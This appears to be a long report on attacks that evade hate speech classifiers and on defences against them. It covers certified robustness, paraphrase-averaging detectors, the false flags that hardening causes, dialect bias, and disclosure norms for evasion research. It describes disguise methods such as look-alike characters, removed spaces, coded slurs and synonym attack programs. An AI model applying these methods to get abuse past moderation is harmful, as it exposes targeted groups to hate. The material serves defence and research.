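A newer certificate adjusts the deletion rate to the length of the text. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) report in *AdaptDel* that this raised the average radius by more than 50% across four datasets. Most of the gain was on long texts, because the method keeps roughly the old rate for short ones. On Yelp reviews, where the classifier predicts one of five ratings, the average radius rose from 0.75 to 0.99 words, so the guarantee covered about one word. Accuracy was 57%, 12 points lower than for an undefended model.

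### A thousand model runs per post

Voting takes a lot of computation. Perspective received about 5,800 requests a second in 2021, so voting on 1,000 copies of each post would have required 5.8 million model runs a second. CERT-ED ran about three times as fast as RanMASK, but the computation needed at that volume would still be very large. A platform could use voting only on doubtful posts or vote on fewer copies, since it needs the large sample only to calculate a certificate.

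Voting on 100 copies offered some protection beyond the certified radius. When Huang's team attacked its classifiers with TextFooler, the synonym program from the HateBench experiments, the undefended model's accuracy on news topics fell to 22%, while CERT-ED's fell to 56%. On film reviews the figures were 8% and 54%. However, the team stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure, which favours a slow defence.

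Some of the protection may also come from hiding whether each change helps the evader. Against TextFooler, SAFER's accuracy on news topics was 79% when the copies voted, but 26% when Zeng's team averaged the underlying scores instead. The copies voted almost unanimously, so changing one word barely moved the total and TextFooler could not identify which changes helped. Zeng and colleagues warn that SAFER's protection drops sharply if an attack changes several words at a time.

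### Changes outside the radius

Certificates based on counting changes cannot protect against someone who says the same thing in completely different words. In one published example, "I want to kill you" becomes "I would love to send you to heaven today". This takes six word changes, the most that CERT-ED can certify at a 90% deletion rate. But the original has five words, and at that rate 59% of its copies would have no words left.

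A certificate can cover some coded language. Replacing one slur with a company's name is a single change, so it could fall within the radius if the rest of the post was hateful enough to win the vote. If the slur was the main evidence, the radius will usually be zero. A post written entirely in code may also be many changes away from any plain version that the classifier would flag.

Changes to spacing use up the radius quickly. Putting a space inside a word counts as two changes, one replaced word and one inserted word, and RanMASK does not cover it. Deleting every space from a 20-word post counts as 20 changes, which exceeds the limit of six. CERT-ED could count characters instead, but the total would still be 19, and Huang's team ran its tests on words. The 10 to 50 harmless words that the Aalto team added to hateful tweets would also exceed the limit.

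Changing one word can make a hateful sentence acceptable, as in the minimal edits by Vidgen's annotators. A classifier that labels both versions correctly cannot have a certified radius of even one word on either, because that one change should alter its label. A large radius may therefore mean that the classifier ignores distinctions it should make. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change a text's meaning in some tasks, and *AdaptDel* describes counting edits as only a stand-in for attacks that preserve meaning.

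### Scoring many versions of the same message

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, start from meaning instead. An evader can change any word but has to keep the message, or there is no point in posting it. Their framework, LLM-SGA, therefore uses the language model LLaMA to write N new versions of a post with the same meaning. A detector scores the post and all the new versions, and the system averages the scores:

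p̄ = (p₀ + p₁ + … + p_N)/(N + 1)

A disguise that fools the detector only in one exact wording then affects just one of the N + 1 scores. The team also proves a lower limit on how often the averaged answer is correct:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ²/((N + 1)δ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the scores across versions, and δ is the distance between their expected value and the threshold. If σ is 0.2 and δ is 0.1, the limit is 60% with 9 new versions and 90% with 39.

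This guarantee is much weaker than a certificate. The formula treats the errors on different versions as independent, but versions from one language model will often share the wording that causes the detector's errors. The expected score also has to be on the correct side of the threshold. If the detector fails to recognise the message itself, as many models did with the polite arguments in SoftHateBench, averaging more versions makes a wrong answer more likely.

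The full system, ARHOCD, adds four detectors to BERT, so scoring a post and ten new versions of it would produce 55 scores. It gives less weight to a version when the detectors disagree about it, and less weight to a detector whose scores vary a lot between versions. A small neural network then refines the weights. The team trains the detectors and this network alternately, on separate data that includes altered texts.

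Chai's team used four attack programs to compare the basic framework with other defences. The table shows attack success rates on tweets that spread rumours, so lower numbers are better.

| Defence | Misspellings | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Several levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 57% | 58% | 44% | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 51% | 49% | 40% | 63% |
| SAFER | 47% | 47% | 45% | 61% |
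| Detecting and restoring altered text | 32% | 30% | 34% | 41% |
| Cleaning by a language model | 19% | 21% | 20% | 35% |
| LLM-SGA, one detector | 16% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| LLM-SGA, five detectors | 12% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

The evaders in these tests know how the detector works, so the results do not depend on keeping it secret. A much simpler defence, in which a language model cleans up each text once before BERT scores it, did nearly as well as LLM-SGA using one detector, and did better against rephrasing. Chai and colleagues describe such cleaning methods as limited, but this one was the strongest single-detector alternative in their comparison.

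The team trained the full ARHOCD system without examples from the program that makes changes at several levels. That program's success rate was 13.2% against ARHOCD and 15.1% against the best rival, after the team had strengthened the rivals with extra detectors and, where they lacked them, extra versions of each text. The rate against ARHOCD rose to 30.7% with BERT as the only detector, but only to 14.2% without the rule that sets the starting weights. Most of the gain therefore came from using several detectors, with comparatively little from the starting-weight rule.

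These results may not apply to hate speech. The study's hate speech dataset has only 998 comments, with 100 set aside for testing, of which about 44 would be hateful. Rewording is riskier with hate speech than with rumours, because a language model is unlikely to tone down a rumour but may soften an insult or refuse to repeat it. Chai's team chose LLaMA because many advanced models refuse to process harmful text. Paraphrasing also did little to restore correct answers in the tests by Sultana's team.

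Coded language also remains a problem. If LLaMA interprets a company's name literally when it stands for an ethnic group, all the new versions it generates will be about the company.

### Undoing disguises and watching accounts

Spelling normalisation converts disguised text into ordinary writing before the classifier scores it. For the few changes it handles completely, it is better than a certificate. If a program turns every look-alike symbol into the plain letter it resembles, the disguised post becomes identical to the plain one, so both get the same score however many letters the evader replaced. Deleting all spaces, as the Aalto team did, has the same effect on changes to spacing. Either step needs only one model run per post.

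Converting look-alike characters works only for symbols that the developers have listed, and it recovered most, but not all, of the lost detections in the tests by Rusert's team. A spell-checker may restore the wrong word, and it leaves correctly spelled synonyms unchanged. Chai and colleagues add that evaders can avoid the patterns a cleaning step relies on. Normalisation therefore works best as a simple addition to a classifier that can handle other kinds of change.

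An evader can rewrite a post in seconds, but an account's history is harder to change. Meta's system can already use that history along with the post. Behaviour can also reveal an evader even when the classifier misjudges the posts, because a program like TextFooler submits hundreds of similar versions of one post. An operator could watch for such bursts or temporarily block the account.

There is little evidence that these measures work, because Hosseini's and Shen's teams recommended them without testing how many evasions they would stop. Neither measure would catch someone who practises on a surrogate model, and someone who loses an account can open another. Account signals would also do little against a person with a long, clean record who posts a single coded insult.

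## Acceptable posts wrongly flagged: the cost of a stricter classifier

Making a classifier harder to evade can lead it to flag more acceptable posts as well as more hateful ones. Acceptable posts are far more common, so even a small rise in the share of them flagged (the false positive rate) can add more wrong flags than a larger rise in the share of hateful posts flagged (recall) adds correct ones.

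Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1% are hateful, and hardens its classifier (the numbers are invented).

| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 93% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 2% |
| Hateful posts flagged | 9,000 | 9,300 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 9,900 | 19,800 |
| Precision | 48% | 32% |

The platform catches 300 more hateful posts and wrongly flags 9,900 more acceptable ones, or 33 for every extra hateful post it catches. This trade-off might be reasonable if flagged posts only go to a human moderator, but it is hard to defend if the platform deletes them automatically.

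The real share of hateful posts may be even lower. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, the same hardening would wrongly flag about 115 acceptable posts for every extra hateful post it caught. The researchers collected the tweets ten minutes after posting, so they would have missed any that Twitter removed sooner.

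Real classifiers also did much worse on these tweets than the invented one does in the table. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. To catch half of the hateful posts in a million, an operator would therefore have to flag around 32,000 posts, of which only about 1,450 would be hateful. GPT-5.1, since superseded, also reached high recall only with very low precision. Many of the tweets that the trained classifiers got wrong were offensive but didn't attack a protected group, and others quoted or mentioned hate speech.

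### What hardening adds

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence that hardening a classifier causes false positives. They ran 25 versions of existing attack programs on toxic comments and removed results that were unnatural or no longer toxic. They then added the rest to the training data of two classifiers, Detoxify and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). For the opposite test, they altered harmless comments until a similar classifier labelled them toxic.

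| Training data | DistilBERT: toxic missed | DistilBERT: harmless flagged | Detoxify: toxic missed | Detoxify: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments | 75% | 56% | 54% | 2% |
| Plus altered toxic texts | 15% | 75% | 23% | 23% |
| Plus altered toxic and harmless texts, balanced | 16% | 53% | 23% | 4% |

All the test texts in the table were altered. Training on altered toxic texts made both classifiers much harder to evade, but also much more likely to flag altered harmless texts. Adding an equal number of altered harmless texts to the training data removed nearly all of the increase in false flags and kept the improved resistance to evasion. The Detoxify percentages are consistent with 2, 29 and 5 texts out of 126, so that sample was probably small. The attack programs had also selected changes that make harmless text look toxic, so ordinary users would be flagged less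 often than these figures suggest.

On ordinary comments, the F1 of both classifiers changed by less than 2 points, so a developer who tested only on those comments would have missed the problem. Balanced training data may also explain why the Korean classifiers trained on disguised neutral sentences avoided the overcorrection that Yang and colleagues found in Chinese.

Hardening a classifier can also increase its errors on unaltered text. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025), BERT's accuracy on unaltered comments fell from 94.9% to 88.7% after the researchers added altered texts to its training data, and RoBERTa's fell from 94.5% to 83.6%. They did not separate false positives from missed toxic comments, but only 7.9% of the test comments were toxic. Even if the retrained RoBERTa missed all of these, it must have flagged at least 9% of the acceptable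 comments, compared with at most 6% before retraining. The same kind of retraining slightly raised accuracy on a dataset of machine-written statements about minorities, so the effect depends heavily on the data.

In the same study, the researchers tested a defence that switches off two of RoBERTa's attention heads, the components that let a transformer relate words to each other. Accuracy on altered comments rose from 0% to 73%, while accuracy on unaltered comments fell by only 0.6 points. But the loss on unaltered comments was 37 points when 90% of the test comments were toxic and 1.7 points when 10% were, which implies that recall fell by about 40 points. Most of the altered comments were harmless ones that the attack had made look toxic, so a model that flagged less of everything would do well on them. Furniturewala and Zubiaga show that these heads mainly detect toxic text, so switching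 them off is a poor defence against people who post abuse.

A more robust classifier isn't necessarily worse on ordinary text. In the test by Lees and colleagues, Perspective's more robust byte-level model ranked unaltered comments about as well as competing models. The test did not measure false positives, however.

### Bias that was there already

Classifiers flagged some groups' posts too often long before anyone made the classifiers harder to evade. If "gay" appears mostly in insults in the training data, a classifier like Davidson's gives the word a high weight, so even a friendly sentence containing it gets a higher score. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Lucas Dixon and colleagues described this problem in 2018 and proposed measuring it with artificial test sentences.

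A year later, Maarten Sap and colleagues similarly found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Part of the problem was in the human labels, because annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also reports that Davidson and two colleagues found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

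The dialect problem persists in some models that are still widely used. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that the classifier toxic-bert gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of text in standard American English. That ratio does not show how many acceptable posts would cross a platform's threshold. Evidence on newer language models is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six of them tended to continue text in standard English even when it began in the dialect, but it did not test them as moderators.

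Hardening a classifier against evasion could worsen dialect bias if the classifier learned to treat nonstandard spelling as a sign of hate speech. Neither *TaeBench* nor Furniturewala and Zubiaga's study reports false positives by dialect, so their results don't show whether this happens.

Language models do seem better at handling the names of groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models on 421 HateCheck sentence templates, changing only the name of the group. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of acceptable statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. This apparent bias shrank to a gap of 3.6 points, with a margin of error that almost reached zero, when the researchers compared only identical sentences. Of the model's 13 errors about Black people, 8 involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes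 only for some groups.

Two of the models also missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Another flagged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to oppose it, even though it had apparently detected the context, since its explanations often described the words as a quotation. The HateCheck sentences are short and leave out much of what makes real posts ambiguous.

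Commercial services make similar mistakes. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five of them, including Perspective and OpenAI's service. The services often relied on group names to predict hate and flagged too many posts that opposed hate speech or used reclaimed slurs.

The automated moderation tool on Twitch, a live-streaming platform, missed most hate speech while blocking much harmless speech. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found that it caught only 22% of hateful messages on its strictest setting. When they replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 of the hateful messages it had missed, it blocked all 110. They also had GPT-4o write harmless sentences that used 20 sensitive phrases in educational or empowering ways. The tool blocked 89.5% of these on a middle setting and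 98.5% on the strictest, although the paper's abstract gives 89.5% as the maximum. Twitch's rules allow such uses when the intent is clear.

### 87 correct flags and 508 wrong ones

In the 2026 HateBench replication, at the threshold that Becker and colleagues used in their accuracy tests, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 acceptable ones. Only about 15% of its flags were correct. In one of the acceptable texts, the writer called gay people awesome and was glad to be gay.

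The researchers suggest that the classifiers react to the word "gay" because people have often used it as an insult. But the pattern did not appear when they reran the analysis on the original study's results, so they conclude that their own thresholds must have caused it. For each classifier, they had chosen the single threshold with the highest F1 across all groups. Such a threshold can work well overall but be much too low for one group.

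Both explanations could be true. If the word raises the scores of friendly texts, the threshold determines how many of them the classifier flags. Many of Perspective's scores are in the middle of the range, so moving its threshold changes more decisions than it would for some other classifiers. However, the new threshold was fairly close to the original study's, and the researchers do not report a test that changed only the threshold.

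The counts are also hard to reconcile with the datasets. The original study generated 324 texts for each group and the replication 486, including refusals, but Perspective flagged 595 texts here. The figures may combine texts from several groups or datasets. The researchers don't say how many acceptable texts Perspective let through, so readers can't calculate a false positive rate. The example shows how badly one threshold can fail a group, but it is not evidence that hardening caused the errors, because the researchers had not hardened Perspective.

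### People with innocent reasons to disguise words

People who aren't abusive also disguise spellings, which makes disguised spelling a less useful warning sign. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) examined more than 200,000 Chinese film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels and found that around 80% of the creators altered words in their captions. They often disguised words about violence or crime, but also superlatives such as "most", apparently because Chinese advertising law restricts them. Zhao chose film summaries because they were likely to contain many disguised words, so other kinds of video probably have fewer. But the study counted only words in which Latin letters replaced Chinese characters, so it missed other disguises.

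Suppose that 20% of hateful posts and 3% of acceptable ones contain a disguised word (these numbers are also invented). In the million posts from the first example, that would be 2,000 hateful posts and 29,700 acceptable ones. Only about 6% of the posts with disguised words would be hateful, even though hateful posts are almost seven times as likely to contain them.

Some people start disguising words after a platform penalises them. Evie Plumb, a sex educator, lost her TikTok account after repeated flags and began altering words about sex and the body, according to the Press Council's *The other side of content moderation*. IPS Journal describes users who disguise words for sexual violence because they fear losing their pages. A classifier made to catch such spellings could penalise these users again.

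The burden may fall most heavily on people who already face discrimination. The University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024) describes research in which the TikTok users who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. The researchers had no public data on removals, so they could not check how often TikTok had suppressed these users' posts. Zhao argues that creators' beliefs about moderation affect their wording more than the moderation itself does. If so, people may keep disguising words even after a platform corrects its classifier.

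### Paying for review, appeals and computing

Human review can correct wrong flags before they do any harm, but it costs money. In the first example, hardening raises the number of flagged posts from 18,900 to 29,100. If a moderator needs 30 seconds for each, the extra 10,200 posts take 85 hours. At $20 an hour, the wage that Tonneau and colleagues assumed before adjusting for local prices, that comes to $1,700 per million posts. Hartmann and colleagues report that some outsourced moderators earn as little as $1.80 an hour, so a platform may pay far less by underpaying people who read abuse all day.

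Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators first check the posts most likely to be hateful and widely seen. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, this system would have prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate speech, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of exposure would have cost about 1.3% of the company's global annual revenue for English alone, and 7.9% for all eight languages in the study. These are probably overestimates, because the researchers assumed a slower review process than platforms are likely to use. Even these figures suggest that Twitter could have afforded much more human review than it had.

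If platforms remove flagged posts before anyone reviews them, users have to appeal. In the example, hardening the classifier doubles the number of wrongly flagged posts, from 9,900 to 19,800. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, note that EFF was already calling for transparency and easy appeals in 2020. Users can appeal only if they know what happened. TikTok, Meta and YouTube say they always tell users about moderation decisions, but The Star (2025) reports that investigations have found platforms quietly limiting the reach of some voices. An appeal also needs a fresh judgement, because a model that applies the same rule to the same post will probably make the same mistake.

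Running the classifier is usually cheaper than having people check its flags. When Hartmann's team compared prices, Microsoft's moderation service charged $0.40 per 1,000 calls, or $400 for a million posts. Scoring each post along with ten rewritten versions, as in the defence by Chai's team, would cost $4,400 at that rate, plus the cost of the rewriting. A certificate that needs 1,000 copies of each post scored would cost $400,000 for the same million posts.

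Researchers often leave these drawbacks out of their papers. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 detection studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, and 44.6% reported computing costs. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report on fairness.

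## What researchers released, withheld and reported first

Researchers who find a way past a hate speech classifier can publish their attack code and altered texts, share them only with people who apply, or keep them private. They can also tell the classifier's operator before the paper appears, so that the operator has time to fix the weakness, a practice security researchers call coordinated disclosure. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a well-established norm in cybersecurity that research on language systems has yet to adopt.

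### Four evasion papers

Gröndahl and colleagues withheld the code for their six changes in 2018 because it consisted of attacks, but offered it to "bona fide" researchers. They did not say how they would decide who qualified. Their paper describes each change in enough detail for a programmer to rebuild it, including how the program chooses which letters to swap. Withholding the code therefore kept the tools from people who can't program and gave everyone else some extra work. The paper's ethics section covers the data and the code but does not mention warning Google, whose Perspective service the team had also fooled.

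Kahu and Ahuja released all their source code and data in a public repository linked from their abstract. The paper has no ethics statement and does not mention warning anyone. The Perspective team knew that the students were using the service, because it raised their limit from 10 to 50 queries a second at their request. The paper does not say what the students had told the team about the project.

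The students also printed their full table of look-alike characters. They point out that a defender could reverse the table to turn the symbols back into ordinary letters. That benefit comes only after an operator installs the fix, but an evader can use the table the day it is published.

The students took their tweets from a dataset whose published version identified tweets only by number. The dataset's creators gave them the texts on request. If the students' public repository includes those texts, anyone can now get them without asking the creators.

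The HateBench team took more precautions. Shen and colleagues sent their draft paper and labelled dataset to OpenAI, Google Jigsaw and the developers of the open-source classifiers, and pointed out the high attack success rates in an accompanying letter. OpenAI and Jigsaw acknowledged the findings. The open-source developers had not replied when the team finished the paper.

The paper gives no date for the letter, so readers can't tell how much time the companies had. An acknowledgement also doesn't show that a company fixed the problem, and the 2026 replication could not show whether the warning had led to a fix.

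Shen and colleagues put their code and data on Zenodo, a research archive, in January 2025, seven months before the conference. According to the archive page, applicants for access must give their name, use an institutional email address and agree to research use only. The team says it checks each applicant by hand. This keeps out anonymous users, but it may also keep out volunteer moderators and independent researchers who have no institution. The paper's first page also gives a GitHub address for the code, and the application form does not restrict access to anything that people can also download there.

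Shen and colleagues recommended that conference reviewers who wanted to check the results attack TweetHate, an open model the reviewers could run themselves, so that the checks would not affect commercial services. The package also contains scripts for attacking Perspective and OpenAI's service, but users must supply their own access keys. The five rewording programs were public before HateBench, so the form mainly restricts the labelled texts, the classifiers' scores and the code that connects everything.

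Becker and colleagues, who repeated the study, also put their code and data behind an access request on Zenodo.

### What the replicators could check

The replication shows how much outsiders can check when a team shares only some of its materials. Becker's team had the exact 120 texts that Shen's team had attacked, and so discovered that six of them had scored below the attack's threshold from the start. With a new sample, the replicators could have reported lower success rates but would have known much less about the cause.

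Becker and colleagues could use the original attack code, but they had to rewrite the missing programs for generating the dataset, labelling it, choosing thresholds and running the classifiers. The attack code was riskier to release than these programs, which would have been of little use to an evader.

The original paper did not state its thresholds either. Becker's team contacted the authors, then worked out the thresholds from the data. The data included each classifier's score for every text and whether it had flagged the text. If the lowest flagged score is 0.36 and the highest unflagged score is 0.35, for example, the threshold must lie between them.

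Shen's team had left out the texts in which a language model refused to answer. The model OPT produced 703 of these refusals in the original study but only 24 in the replication. Without the original texts, Becker and colleagues could not tell whether the model had behaved differently or the two teams had labelled its output differently.

Gröndahl and colleagues ran the published code from an earlier paper that had reported a large improvement from combining an LSTM with decision trees. They could not reproduce the improvement and got a better score from the LSTM alone, which they could discover only because the code was available.

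### Eighty papers on language security

Lent and colleagues examined how common such precautions are. They selected 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language systems, published from 2019 to 2024, from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for research on language processing. They checked each paper for a discussion of ethics, a mention of misuse, a declaration of coordinated disclosure and a link to code.

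Of the 80 papers, 41 (51%) did not discuss ethics. Only 37% mentioned that someone might misuse the work, and none reported warning an operator before publication. Thirty-six percent had no usable public code, including papers with broken links and papers whose repositories contained only a description file.

Papers on adversarial attacks, a group that includes classifier evasion, mentioned misuse least often, while papers on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, mentioned it most often. Researchers may find evasion less alarming because many of its methods are simple, but this is a guess.

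The papers report no disclosure to companies, partly because most of them attacked or defended freely available models such as BERT, or small models that the researchers had trained themselves, so there was often no live service to repair. Some teams may also have warned a company without saying so in the paper. However, Lent and colleagues found no declared disclosure in papers that tested commercial models either.

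The survey covers language security in general and includes very little on hate speech. It also leaves out work published elsewhere, such as HateBench, which appeared at a security conference, where researchers are more familiar with coordinated disclosure.

Lent and colleagues regard the missing code as a problem for defenders, though leaving it out might look like caution. Attackers have a strong motive to rebuild a method from its description and will make time for it, while defenders are busy with alerts, incidents and maintenance, so they are more likely to put it off. Attackers may therefore be ready first when a paper comes without code.

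This argument is convincing for skilled attackers, but many people who post abuse lack those skills. The users in the 4chan and TikTok cases learned their disguises from news stories, blocked words and one another. A ready-made program would give such people an ability they don't have and could hardly get from a mathematical description.

Lent and colleagues also show how slow defenders are compared with attackers, citing a report by the security company Rapid7 that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited software vulnerabilities within a day of their disclosure. This finding supports warning operators early more than it supports publishing code, because defenders who receive the code when everyone else does may still have less than a day to respond.

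The surveyed authors also disagreed about whether anyone can misuse a defence. Some wrote that misuse of their defence was unlikely or impossible, and one team presented its work as morally noble. Another team warned that people could study its defence to get round it. Yang's team published Chinese sentence pairs to improve classifiers, and Kang's team later used them to train models that disguise text, which gives the warning some support.

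### Warning an operator in practice

Lent and colleagues advise researchers to contact the affected company 60 to 90 days before publication and to say in the paper that they did so. They recommend releasing example code when appropriate. They say researchers who decide against it should explain why and consider whether to publish the method at all.

In a clear precedent from outside the survey, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to copy part of a commercial language model and reported it to OpenAI. They released their paper in 2024, after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

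The same timetable is harder to apply to a classifier. A programmer can often repair ordinary software by correcting a few lines, but a weakness in a language model may come from how the whole model works, and retraining can be very expensive. Ninety days is probably enough to add a step that converts look-alike symbols, but Perspective still had trouble with missing spaces in tests published four years after the Aalto paper.

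The number of models also makes it hard to warn developers before publication. Reviewers often expect researchers to test a method on many systems, and researchers must contact each system's developer separately. When Shen's team searched Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, it found 62 hate speech classifiers for English. Many probably share the same weaknesses, but no single person can repair them all.

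For openly available models, Lent and colleagues suggest emailing the developers or posting a report on the model's GitHub or Hugging Face page. Email is safer because evaders can read a public report as soon as the developers can.

### Checklists, ethics boards and conference rules

Guidance written for language research in general is often too broad for work on evasion. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) proposes a checklist on dual use, which it defines as the malicious reuse of research products developed without harmful intent. The code from an evasion study fits this definition unusually closely, because an abuser would use it as designed, to get hateful text past a classifier.

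The checklist grew out of a 2022 survey that 48 language-processing professionals completed, 44 of them in Europe or North America. Of the 48, 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. About a third took no steps to prevent misuse. People interested in the subject were more likely to finish the questionnaire, so the field as a whole may well do less.

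The checklist has eight questions. Authors state whether they have explained the intended use of their work, and whether others could use it for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. They also state whether they used any available resources to limit misuse, whether they had ethics training that covered misuse, and whether an ethics board reviewed and approved the work.

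Lent and colleagues object that a security paper will typically answer "yes" to the questions about military use, oppression and manipulation. A program that rewords hate speech until a classifier no longer flags it can harm marginalised groups, and so can a good description of the program. A "yes" therefore doesn't help authors decide whether to release the program openly, share it on application or withhold it. Even so, a team that had to write down its answer would have considered misuse, which most of the surveyed papers never mentioned.

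The question about ethics boards can miss people whom reworded hate speech might reach later, because research on human subjects concerns only people who take part in a study. The HateBench researchers labelled all the texts themselves, so their board did not consider the study to be in that category. Kaffee and colleagues describe a proposal for a second kind of board, which would review a project's possible effects on society before the work begins.

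Authors also have to decide how to print abusive text. Gröndahl's team replaced a swear word with a single letter in the paper but used the full word in its tests. Shen's team put a warning on the first page and chose a relatively mild example. Kahu and Ahuja printed several slurs in full in a table of target groups, where abbreviations would have worked as well. In 2022, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published a general framework that covers harm to the people a text describes, those who handle the data and those who publish it. Masking a slur spares the reader but doesn't make evasion harder, since anyone who wants to disguise the word already knows it.

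Conferences increasingly require authors to address such matters. USENIX Security, where HateBench appeared, began requiring statements on ethics and on open science with its 2025 meeting. In the ACL's reviewing system, authors indicate on a checklist whether they have discussed the potential risks of their work. Neither requirement obliges authors to warn an operator, and such rules can have little effect. The papers in the survey came from venues that expect authors to follow the computing profession's code of ethics, yet half did not discuss ethics.

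### Classifiers that anyone can download

Some organisations publish the classifier itself. The 62 models that Shen's team found had been downloaded 98,861 times in a month, and the seven most popular accounted for 97% of those downloads. About two thirds of the downloads were of one model, LFTW, from the project in which Vidgen's team paid people to write evasive examples. Data from which an evader could learn what had fooled a classifier therefore also helped to produce the most popular model. Download counts include automated downloads and do not show whether people wanted to moderate a forum or test disguised hate speech.

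OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Like CoPE, it classifies a text using a written policy that the user supplies, but it also returns its reasoning. OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched in 2025 to provide free safety software to platforms that might not be able to build their own. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

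Evaders can test disguised posts on such a model without being observed. But a platform that uses the model writes its own policy and decides what happens to flagged posts, and it can keep both private. A disguise that works under the policy an evader tests with may therefore fail under the platform's.

Fixes are also harder to deliver than in an online service, because each forum has to install the new version, and anyone who kept a copy of the old one can still use it.

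### What EU law requires platforms to reveal

Researchers mostly choose what to disclose, but platforms in the European Union have legal duties under the Digital Services Act. The strictest rules apply to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Who receives it | What platforms have to provide | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Terms that describe the moderation tools, including automated ones; reasons for each removal or restriction, including whether automation was involved | No individual reasons for deceptive commercial posts sent in bulk |
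| The public | Regular reports on automated moderation, with indicators of accuracy and possible error rates | Small companies are mostly exempt; very large platforms may cut sensitive details from their published risk assessments and audits |
| Vetted researchers | Data from very large platforms for studying systemic risks in the EU | A platform may ask for changes to a request that would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information |
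| Regulators | On request, an explanation of how a very large platform's algorithms work and how it tests them | No right to cut details for security reasons |

The Act does not require a platform to publish its model, training data or thresholds. If a platform removes a user's coded insult, the user is entitled to know which rule it applied and whether software detected the post, but not which word raised the score. Even knowing that software detected the post could help an evader, because the disguises that fool a classifier are often different from those that fool a person.

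Very large platforms also have to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. Speakers of a language with a low figure would learn that moderation is failing them, and evaders would learn where to try. But evaders would still have to experiment, because the figures alone do not show which disguises work.

Under the law, researchers apply for access to the data, as they do with HateBench, but a regulator decides who qualifies. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. Only approved researchers can see the data, but they have to make their results public free of charge, including any findings about weaknesses.

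A platform that objects to a data request on security grounds must propose another way to provide suitable data. If it cuts details from a published risk assessment or audit, it must send regulators the complete version and explain the cuts. A company could still use the security exception to hide a weakness that was merely embarrassing, but regulators could see what the company had cut and challenge the decision.

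## When publication helps evaders more than defenders: the cases compared

A published weakness helps both people who want to exploit it and people who want to repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to work out which group gains more. They wrote the paper after OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its text generator, GPT-2, in 2019. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where coordinated disclosure is normal. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this practice suits AI research and set out the conditions under which it would.

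### What decides the balance

Evaders may already have the knowledge a paper publishes, or may be about to get it by experimenting or talking to each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession, and the more of it evaders have, the less publication helps them. For example, evaders learned little from a paper reporting that misspellings work, but they were much less likely to discover by hand what TextFooler finds after hundreds of queries.

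Researchers sometimes argue that their paper is harmless because another team would soon publish the same thing, or because earlier papers contain most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because a field would publish everything if all its researchers accepted it. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. When Vidgen's team said its evasive examples were unlikely to be misused, it relied partly on the argument that Shevlane and Dafoe reject.

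Some evaders will never read a research paper, and others lack the skill, data or computing power to apply one. Much also depends on whether knowing how a detector works helps people avoid it. For hate speech classifiers it usually does, because a list of the features a classifier relies on is also a list of things to change. Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a model that both generates and detects fake news. When its developers used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector had been trained on many of them.

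Knowledge of attacks can also help defenders, as when Vidgen's annotators used published attacks to write training examples. This isn't true in every field, since the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

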